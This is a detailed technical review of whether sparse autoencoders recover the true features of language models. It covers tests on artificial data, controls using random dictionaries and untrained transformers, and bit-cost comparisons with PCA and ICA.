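New combinations of features lowered the probe's accuracy. With 100 features, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 88% for a classifier using the coefficients from classical dictionary learning. So a good dictionary can generalise better than a linear probe when features appear in new combinations. DeepMind's linear probe hardly got worse on its unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that those prompts posed a different sort of problem.

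### Comparing the loss at the true dictionary

Artificial data also let researchers test the optimizer account directly against the objective account. They can put the true feature directions into an SAE, compute its training loss, and compare that with the loss of the trained SAE.

| Loss at the true dictionary | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Lower than at the learned one | Training missed a better solution, so the optimizer failed |
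| Higher than at the learned one | The objective prefers a wrong dictionary |
| The same, but the strengths are still wrong | The encoder is too weak, or the activation has lost the information |

A fair comparison with the true dictionary requires both SAEs to have the same sparsity and the true directions to be paired with the encoder that suits them best. When features overlap, finding that encoder means freezing the decoder at the true directions and training the encoder.

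In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, the learned SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Better training could not have helped, because the wrong dictionary had a lower error on the training objective than the true one.

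A case with two perpendicular features shows why. Suppose each appears alone on 20% of inputs, both appear on 40%, and neither appears on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. With the true dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, for an expected error of 0.4. If the first latent is instead tilted about 38 degrees towards the second feature, it reconstructs the first feature less well when it appears alone but captures nearly all of the activation when both appear. The expected error falls to about 0.09.

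An SAE with too few active latents mixes a little of each correlated feature into the others. For features that rarely occur together, the mixture is negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter". They also started an SAE at the true dictionary, on data with five features and an average of two active, and set its L0 (the average number of active latents) to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary, which rules out the explanation that it never found the right region.

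The same data can also produce an optimizer failure. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, the SAE still ended with many wrong latents. The true dictionary reconstructs these activations almost perfectly at an L0 of 11, so a better solution existed that training did not reach. Starting too high, at 20, and lowering L0 to 11 did not cause this problem. The labels *optimizer* and *objective* therefore apply more to particular training runs than to SAEs in general, and one wrong setting can lead to both kinds of failure.

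*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that poor local solutions are common even in simple two-layer ReLU networks, so finding them in sparse autoencoders is unsurprising.

Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the loss at the true dictionary. For the equally common features, the rough estimate above puts the true dictionary's explained variance at a little over 70%, compared with 67% for the SAEs that failed. This suggests that the optimizer is at fault, as does TopK's success on the same data, but the margin is too small for a rough estimate to settle the question. Training only the encoder, with the decoder frozen at the true directions, would settle it.

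#### Choosing L0 for a real model

These results help explain why newer SAE designs reconstructed better without making better probes. Researchers usually compare designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. If that L0 is too low, a dictionary of mixtures can score better than the true one.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average overlap between pairs of latent directions as an indicator, because it was smallest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200, and performance on over 100 probing tasks peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so these results agree with the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that allowing more active latents helped. For some layers, the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0, so the indicator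 is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at picking the best one.

### Right directions, wrong strengths

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a case where the true dictionary minimises the loss but the SAE still gives the wrong feature strengths. One of three features lies along one axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

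No encoder could fix this, because feature strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation. The problem is that the activation combines too many features, as in the one-dimensional code.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. The true directions are then an optimal solution, and the SAE recovers every feature's strength correctly. But the theorem assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and a space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ such directions. Most versions of the superposition hypothesis are interesting only if language models have far more than two features per dimension.

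Cui and colleagues also leave the sparsity penalty out of their analysis, which undermines two of their stronger claims. Four latents that point both ways along any two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every activation in a plane exactly. So if a network stores five features as a pentagon, the true directions can't be the best solution, as they claim. If it stores four features as two perpendicular opposite pairs, the true directions are one of infinitely many best solutions, rather than the unique one they claim. A sparsity penalty would favour the true directions in the second case, because they need only one active latent to represent a lone feature, while a rotated set needs two.

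Their conclusion that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity is therefore too strong. Their experiment with 200 features in 20 dimensions better supports a weaker claim. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them.

### More realistic artificial data

Real features are unlikely to be independent. A golden retriever is always a dog, and dogs often appear with leashes. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger dataset with such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. About 10,880 of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be active at once. *SynthSAEBench* recommends an SAE with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features.

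*SynthSAEBench* is also less crowded than the data of Korznikov and colleagues. In the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA with the true dictionary began to work reliably at about $2k\ln(d/k)$ dimensions, for $d$ features with $k$ active. By that rule, the data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features and 20 active, needed about 203 dimensions but had 100. *SynthSAEBench* needs about 420 and has 768. Correlations between features may raise the requirement, but failures on this dataset are harder to attribute to a lack of the information needed to recover the features.

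None of the SAE types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs were best at matching the true directions and detecting when features were active, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but did poorly on the other two measures. They choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. This flexible search let them reduce the reconstruction error by fitting interference between features, without learning the features.

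That result complicates the case for stronger algorithms. A better search recovers feature strengths more accurately when the true dictionary is known, but while the dictionary is still being learned, it can also reconstruct the data well enough with wrong directions that there is less pressure to correct them. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry when they chose the simple encoder in 2023. Classical dictionary learning did well on small problems despite its strong search, so the risk seems to depend on which search one uses and how.

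Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same dataset and got a different ranking. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, though their comparison did not include plain TopK. The two teams also used different training settings and different measures of recovery. Until someone reconciles the results, anyone who claims that one SAE type finds true features better than another needs to specify the settings. All four types improved when Korznikov and colleagues raised L0 to 100, well above the 34 features that are active on average, which fits the view that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

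Artificial data can test the benchmarks as well as the SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this dataset and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had learned the true features. On the test of removing spurious correlations, SAEs that had learned the features better tended to score worse when the test switched off many latents. A low score on that test is therefore not evidence against an SAE, let alone against the superposition hypothesis.

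### From artificial data to language models

These experiments bear on the probability that an SAE fails if superposition is true. Someone who put it at 0.3 in 2023 now has good reason to raise it, and the reason doesn't come from the benchmark losses they are trying to explain. If they put the probability of failure without superposition at 0.9, then by Bayes' rule a failed benchmark would have lowered odds of 4:1 on superposition to about 1.3:1. If they raise the first probability to 0.8, the odds fall only to about 3.6:1.

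The second probability may need to rise too. In the main experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, the 50 features were perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. An SAE with too low an L0 still learned the wrong directions. An SAE could fail in the same way on a network whose features lie on rotated perpendicular axes, the version of the no-surplus account that seemed easiest for SAEs.

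Language models may not resemble any of these datasets. The researchers chose how many features to include, gave each a single direction, and mostly placed the directions at random. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, by contrast, the features formed pairs and pentagons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their dataset a lower bound because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. That is a reasonable assumption, but training could arrange a real network's features in a way that makes them easier to find than random ones. Success on artificial data may not transfer to real models either. TopK's large advantage on artificial data disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues compared it with partly random dictionaries on real activations.

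The best evidence of a resemblance is that *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, such as poor probing results and Matryoshka SAEs that reconstruct badly but score well. But its data includes correlations and hierarchies as well as superposition, and any of these might produce the patterns. A useful control would remove superposition by using no more than 768 features, all perpendicular, while keeping the frequencies, correlations and hierarchies. Patterns that still appeared would not help determine whether language models use superposition, so the ones to look for in real models would be those that disappeared.

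## Comparisons with partly random dictionaries and untrained models

On real networks, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect scores: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well a language model can describe its latents, how well single latents detect concepts, and how cleanly swapping latents changes the network's answers. SAEs often score well on all of these. But a high score is good evidence that an SAE has found the network's features only if a dictionary that had found nothing would score much lower. If the two would score about the same, a slightly disappointing score is also weak evidence that the SAE has failed.

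### Three ways to keep part of an SAE random

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension. That gave 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Alongside them they trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and training adjusts only when and how strongly the latent is active.
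- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the latent's direction.

In the table's results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen decoder was the best control on three of the four tests. It scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for full training, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder was the best control on sparse probing, with 0.69 against 0.72 for full training.

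| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability here means how accurately a language model can use a description of a latent to predict which passages activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test and on probing.

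The fully frozen versions reconstruct much worse than the trained SAE. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 partly because the researchers drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the score was 0.43. A random dictionary of this size would do about as well on activations with no structure at all. By the rough estimate from the artificial data, the best 160 of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions overlap with any given activation by about 0.065 on average, and adding them up explains about 41% of its variance. For Llama, the same estimate gives 30%, and the measured value was 27%.

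In the causal editing test, researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latents to copy from one to the other. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama collapsed in training and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, close to the 0.527 of the fully trained SAE of the same type. At that layer, and at layer 19 of Gemma, trained and random SAEs score alike because neither edits much. At layer 12, where the trained SAE edits well, the soft-frozen version matches it and the frozen decoder is barely better than doing nothing.

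Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

### What a nearly random dictionary can still learn

A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its initial direction has turned by about 37 degrees. Its component perpendicular to the initial direction has length 0.6, and training can point that component in any perpendicular direction. If training turned the latent this far towards one feature, its cosine with that feature would reach about 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

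Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to reach an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent could still be strongly aligned with it. They suspect that SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions without discovering features. A tenth of the way through one ordinary training run, the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, while most of its directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their initial directions. The soft-frozen control may therefore be closer to an ordinary SAE early in training than to a random one.

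Results with a tighter limit partly support their suspicion. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Small movements clearly matter for reconstruction, since even the tightest version did far better than the frozen decoder, but it is unclear whether those movements are towards features. Subtracting each latent's starting direction and comparing the remainder with the directions in a fully trained dictionary could help test this.

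The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls have fully trained encoders, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two scores. It does clearly worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averages 0.90. The decoder controls still show that training an encoder around thousands of arbitrary directions also produces latents that a language model can describe, so interpretable latents are not unique to one correct dictionary.

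A large dictionary also helps the controls. To probe with one latent, researchers use labels to pick the best from tens of thousands, some of which will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this. In causal editing, a random dictionary can similarly benefit from supervision through the trained mask.

Coates and Ng (2011) had reported a similar result in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. They classified small photographs using dictionaries of 1,600 entries. With the same sparse encoder, accuracy was 78.5% for a learned dictionary, 76.6% for one made of randomly chosen image patches, and 74.0% for one made of random numbers. Most of the performance came from the encoder rather than from what the dictionary had learned.

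SAEs may also represent a concept through a group of latents, so tests of single latents may understate what training achieves. When the tests used five latents instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the best control grew in five of the six combinations of layer and SAE type. But the lead was still only 3 to 8%, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that groups of latents offer little more evidence of learning than single ones. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

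### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

Another kind of control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also ran trained models on pure noise, replacing each occurrence of a token with a new random vector.

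In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly on the usual measures: explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the main interpretability score, for which a language model judges whether highlighted tokens fit a latent's description. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. With noise as input, the interpretability score fell to about chance.

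The latents themselves differed between trained and random networks. In random networks, many responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activity. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Combining entropy with the accuracy of the latents' descriptions separated the networks even better. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions. In random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to be.

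A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* explains that the average scores hid this difference because single-token latents raise a random network's average. "Active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. According to the thread, Bricken and colleagues also found single-token latents when they tried a random network in 2023, and could make little sense of the other latents.

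Heap and colleagues suggest that the text a network receives may already be in superposition, and that random layers preserve it. The argument is short. If an input is $x = Dz$, with sparse strengths $z$ and feature directions in $D$, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The strengths are unchanged, and only the directions differ. An SAE could find the new directions just as it could have found the old ones.

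Token identity is an example. The Pythia models tested have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and at most 4,096 dimensions. If every token has its own random vector, the first layer holds about 50,000 features, exactly one of which is active at a time, and picking the token whose vector overlaps most with the activation identifies it almost without error. An untrained network can therefore meet Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, with at least 12 recoverable features per dimension. This would also explain why the scores collapsed when each appearance of a token got a new vector.

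An SAE can correctly find features in a random network when the vocabulary supplies them. This is no evidence either way about whether *training* leads networks to store more features than they have dimensions, which is the claim people care about. To support that claim, researchers would need to count the features that the network computes and leave out those that the vocabulary supplies.

Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network. One was a mixture of 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and the other was Gaussian noise. SAEs could reconstruct the original mixture with much sparser codes than the original noise, but the difference was small for the network's outputs. Good sparse reconstruction may therefore partly reflect the network's architecture, even when the input contains no features.

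Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They cite an earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in untrained ones. Chess is an unusually good test because researchers can compute the true state of the board.

### Scores that separate learned dictionaries from random ones

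*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether two SAEs trained from different random seeds find latents that do the same thing. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, then separately removed the contribution of its closest match in the second SAE. The pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

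Some gap is expected, because two sets of random directions will almost never agree. Still, the pass rates of 12 to 70% show that training leads separate SAEs to learn some of the same latents. That counts against the view that all dictionaries are equally good, though the agreement could reflect the images as much as the model. Agreement also depended on dictionary width. In one layer, halving the dictionary from 6,144 latents to 3,072 raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%. Some of the extra latents in the wider dictionary may be arbitrary, or they may represent rare features that an SAE trained on only 4,000 images couldn't learn reliably.

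Reconstruction also distinguishes learned dictionaries from fully frozen ones, but measures of how specific the latents are may not. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied SAEs to vectors that summarise satellite images. In one dataset, 88% of latents matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas the median dimension of the original vectors matched 12. An SAE with a frozen random decoder showed the same pattern, so Benson and colleagues attribute it to sparsity alone. The pattern is therefore not strong evidence that the trained SAE had separated mixed concepts, which weakens one of the original arguments for SAEs, that their latents are more specific than neurons. Training did improve reconstruction, cutting the unexplained variance to an eighth of the random version's.

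Some metrics even give higher scores to SAEs with little or no training. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an untrained SAE scored higher than trained ones on CKNNA, a measure of similarity between representations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scores on two tests that switch off 500 latents fell as the SAEs trained.

### What the five accounts predict

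The no-surplus account needs two rows here because its two versions make opposite predictions.

| Account | Expected lead of a trained SAE over partly random ones |
|---|---|
| Task-mismatch | Large for reconstruction and for agreement between seeds, but possibly small on tasks that need something else |
| Optimizer | Small at first, and larger with better training |
| Objective | Large for reconstruction, small for anything that needs the network's own features |
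| Structured-feature | Large for reconstruction, small for single latents and larger for groups |
| No-surplus, rotated perpendicular axes | Large on most tests, since these axes should be easy to find |
| No-surplus, no privileged features | Large for reconstruction at most, with little agreement between seeds |

The results fit the objective account fairly well, since training helps most with what the objective rewards. The larger lead with five latents fits the structured-feature account, but an SAE that split ordinary features into several latents would also produce it. The results are harder to reconcile with a sound dictionary, because causal editing tests the model's own behaviour, and the soft-frozen control matched full training on that test. They also count somewhat against the rotated-axes version of the no-surplus account. But the other version predicts small leads on the same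 tests as the objective account, so the controls barely change how likely superposition is.

Every account except the one with no privileged features predicts that trained networks should have latents that untrained networks lack, for properties more complex than single tokens. Heap and colleagues found such latents, but perpendicular features would explain them just as well as overlapping features would.

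### How large a lead would count as evidence

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on the standard one-latent probing test, or 0.016 on the automated interpretability test, for the difference to be reliable. The probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69 differ by less than 0.035, though each is an average over three seeds rather than a single run. Given how much the scores varied between seeds, researchers would need about ten seeds of each kind of dictionary to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably.

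The next step is to work out how much a score should change our minds. Suppose dictionaries that have found the network's features score $\Delta$ higher on average than those that haven't, and scores in both groups vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$. A score equal to the higher average is then

$$e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

times as likely to come from a good dictionary as from a bad one, and for a score equal to the lower average the ratio is reversed. With $\Delta = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.025$, roughly the values for single-latent probing, the ratio is only about 2.

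Suppose the odds of superposition are 4:1, as before, and the SAE finds the features with probability 0.3 if superposition holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. The higher score then raises the odds only to 4.8:1, and the lower score reduces them only to 3.6:1. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 0.03, the same two results would give 12:1 and 3.1:1, as a perfect test would. A weak test therefore makes both success and failure uninformative. A lead of three or four standard deviations, about 0.1 for probing and 0.15 to 0.2 for causal editing at layer 12, is enough to remove most of that weakness.

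This calculation assumes that a good dictionary would score about as well as today's trained SAEs, but nobody knows whether it would. If a dictionary of the network's real features would score 0.95 on single-latent probing, then 0.72 and 0.69 are both poor scores, and the test may still be able to tell good dictionaries from bad ones. Random dictionaries show how a bad dictionary scores, but researchers also need to know how a good one scores. On artificial data, they can find out by testing a dictionary made of the true features, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* did. For language models, the nearest substitute would be a network trained on a task like chess, where researchers know some of what the network must represent.

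Trained dictionaries already lead random ones in explained variance by dozens of times the variation between seeds. But a dictionary can reconstruct well without containing the right features, as happened with the artificial data, so a better control would be a dictionary that reconstructs equally well using directions known to be wrong.

Even a large lead over these controls would not show that a network has more features than dimensions. The controls have as many latents as the SAEs, and an SAE could beat them all by finding only a rotated set of perpendicular axes, which cannot outnumber the layer's dimensions. A test of whether features outnumber dimensions has to compare the SAE with a method limited to at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, such as principal or independent component analysis.

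## Overcomplete dictionaries against orthogonal bases at equal cost

If a network has more features than dimensions, and only a few of them are active at once, an overcomplete dictionary should describe its activations more compactly than any basis of perpendicular directions. Comparing the two looks like the most direct test of superposition that SAEs could offer, because an orthogonal basis can't have more directions than the space has dimensions. The neurons form such a basis, but they are a weak baseline because features can lie at any angle to them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they capture, is a fairer one.

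Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of a code as the error that the best orthogonal code of the same width makes in recovering the features, minus the code's own error. Nobody can calculate this for a language model, because the features are unknown. Researchers instead measure how well each method reconstructs the activations, which gives an orthogonal basis an unfair advantage, because $m$ orthogonal directions reconstruct every activation in $m$ dimensions perfectly. An overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct better only if the comparison limits cost, so the result depends on how cost is defined.

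### Four kinds of cost

- **Active entries.** Each method may use $k$ directions per activation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) follows this convention. It counts active latents and treats the dictionary as shared infrastructure that costs nothing.
- **Dictionary size.** Each method may store the same number of directions. An orthogonal basis can't have more than $m$, so an equal comparison means shrinking the SAE.
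- **Bits at equal error.** Each method may send the same number of bits per activation, or must reach the same error with as few as possible.
- **Training compute.** Each method gets the same computing budget.

To send an activation with a dictionary of $n$ entries, a sender has to say which $k$ are active and how strong each one is. With $B$ bits per strength, this takes

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k} + kB$$

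bits. Naming one entry out of 16 costs 4 bits, and naming 64 out of 3,072 costs 444. A dense orthogonal code has nothing to name, because it sends every coordinate. If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian distribution, an ideal code needs

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits to send it with an average squared error of $D$. Other distributions with the same variance need no more than that.

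A dictionary can have fewer active latents on average and still need more bits to specify which ones are active. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows this with two yes-or-no features, A and B. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can add a third for "A and B" and keep the other two for inputs with only one of the features. The third latent always lowers the average number of active latents. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other. The average then falls from 0.2 to 0.19, but the bits needed rise from 0.938 to 0.954. If each feature is still present on 10% of inputs but the two occur together on 8%, the third latent also reduces the bits needed, from 0.94 to 0.69. Choosing a dictionary by bits therefore avoids some of the unhelpful splitting that results from minimising the number of active latents.

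Training compute matters mainly to someone choosing a tool. Liu and Han (2026) note in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, while their classical method used a million activations per layer. Using less compute doesn't bring a method any closer to the network's features. Compute bears on superposition only through the optimizer account, on which an SAE trained with little compute would fall further short of the best dictionary.

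### How many bits an SAE saves

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the bit count to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an average of 65 active per token. They allowed 7 bits for each active latent's strength and $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.6$ bits to identify the latent, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

The errors in this comparison were not equal. The SAE explained 93% of the variance, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues treated the raw activations as lossless, and they call the comparison slightly unfair for that reason. It is more than slightly unfair. If an orthogonal code may also lose 7% of the variance, and the variance is spread evenly over the coordinates, the Gaussian formula gives

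$$768 \times \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473$$

bits, only 5% more than the SAE. An even spread is the worst case, so real activations would need fewer. On the other hand, the figure of 1,405 includes the order in which the sender names the latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Using $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ brings the SAE down to about 1,103 bits. Both totals are upper limits, and they are too loose to pick a winner.

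Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, since identifying the text takes $128 \times 15.6$ bits and recording its strength takes 7. That is well below the 5,376 bits for raw activations. This code amounts to sending the text and letting the receiver run the model. It contains no features, so an enormous dictionary can use fewer bits than raw activations for reasons unrelated to superposition.

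#### Which error to hold equal

Explained variance can also be a misleading measure of error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. This variance comes from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

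In one layer of GPT-2, the dominant direction held 97% of the variance. If the 93% of variance explained that Ayonrinde and colleagues quote includes a direction like this, an orthogonal code could match the SAE with about 2.3 bits. It would drop 767 coordinates, losing 3% of the variance, and encode the remaining one with an error of 4% of that coordinate's variance.

Delisle and Tan therefore measured how much of the variance outside the dominant direction each method left unexplained. In GPT-2, an SAE with 3,072 latents, 64 of them active, left 14.1%. PCA left 54.5% when it used the same 64 components for every activation, and 36.2% when it used the best 64 for each one. SAEs also left less unexplained than both versions of PCA in the other models compared, although they still left between 12% and 33%.

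The SAE does much better than the orthogonal code when we compare them by active entries. To compare them by bits, we can let the orthogonal code send every coordinate coarsely instead of a few precisely. With 7 bits per strength, the SAE's code takes $444 + 448 = 892$ bits. The PCA result implies that 64 coordinates hold 45.5% of the variance and the other 700 or so hold 54.5%. Even if the variance is spread evenly within each group, which is again the worst case, an ideal orthogonal code of 892 bits leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained, the same as the SAE.

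This tie depends on using 7 bits for each strength. Using 4 bits would add little to the SAE's error and would shorten its code to 700 bits, and at that length the orthogonal code's error could be as high as 20%. A practical orthogonal code would do somewhat worse than the ideal one, but it would benefit from real variances being less even than the calculation assumes. Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary changes little, since 3,072 directions spread over a million tokens add about 17 bits per token and a basis adds about 4. This rough estimate suggests that most of the SAE's large lead in active entries disappears when the codes are compared in bits.

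Two dictionaries can also have the same sparsity and error but contain different latents. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random seeds and looked at the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. On average, only 6.4% of them had a close match in another run. Adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients raised this to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%. With TopK alone, training can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of latents, none of which is clearly better on sparsity or error.

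### A basis that can lean

Another reason PCA is a weak baseline is that it selects directions for variance rather than sparsity and requires them to be perpendicular. Suppose two independent sparse features of equal variance lie 60 degrees apart in a plane. The first principal component falls halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and the second is perpendicular to the first. PCA recovers neither feature, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

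Independent component analysis (ICA) can find sparse features. It first whitens the activations, stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible, which favors sparse features because they are usually zero and occasionally large. The resulting directions are perpendicular in the whitened space but generally not in the original space. Because ICA can therefore handle overlapping features, yet never returns more directions than there are dimensions, it is a better baseline than PCA for testing whether having more directions than dimensions is useful.

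The SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues were more interpretable than ICA mainly in the earlier layers. The sparsity of SAE latents explained only a small part of this lead. Latents are rarely active, while a principal or independent component is nonzero on nearly every input. To test whether this mattered, the researchers kept only the $K$ largest components on each input, with $K$ set to the average number of active latents.

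Having more directions than dimensions doesn't explain the latents' interpretability either. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries with fewer entries than the layer has dimensions, and the latents in these were about as interpretable as those from dictionaries up to eight times as wide as the layer. The wider dictionaries were better at reconstruction.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They edited activations so that a model completing a sentence about Alice and Bob would give a different name, and counted how many directions they had to change. SAEs needed fewer changes than PCA, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not. Both results suggest that the advantage comes from sparsity, which a network without superposition could also have. In the layers inside the model's feed-forward blocks, so many latents never became active that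 the remaining ones sometimes didn't outnumber the dimensions.

#### A stronger version of ICA

Liu and Han think earlier studies underestimated ICA because they used standard software that works poorly on language models. On a million raw activations per layer, Liu and Han's version of the algorithm converged by the usual criterion in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. When they rescaled every activation to the same length and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had settled, they got acceptable fits in 10 layers. This makes Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with ICA harder to rely on, though it doesn't prove that their ICA baseline was poor, because they studied a different model.

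Liu and Han then tested ICA against public SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Averaged over eight sparse probing datasets, ICA did about as well as the SAEs and better than PCA. On Gemma, ICA also did better than SAEs restricted to dictionaries of roughly the same size as its basis.

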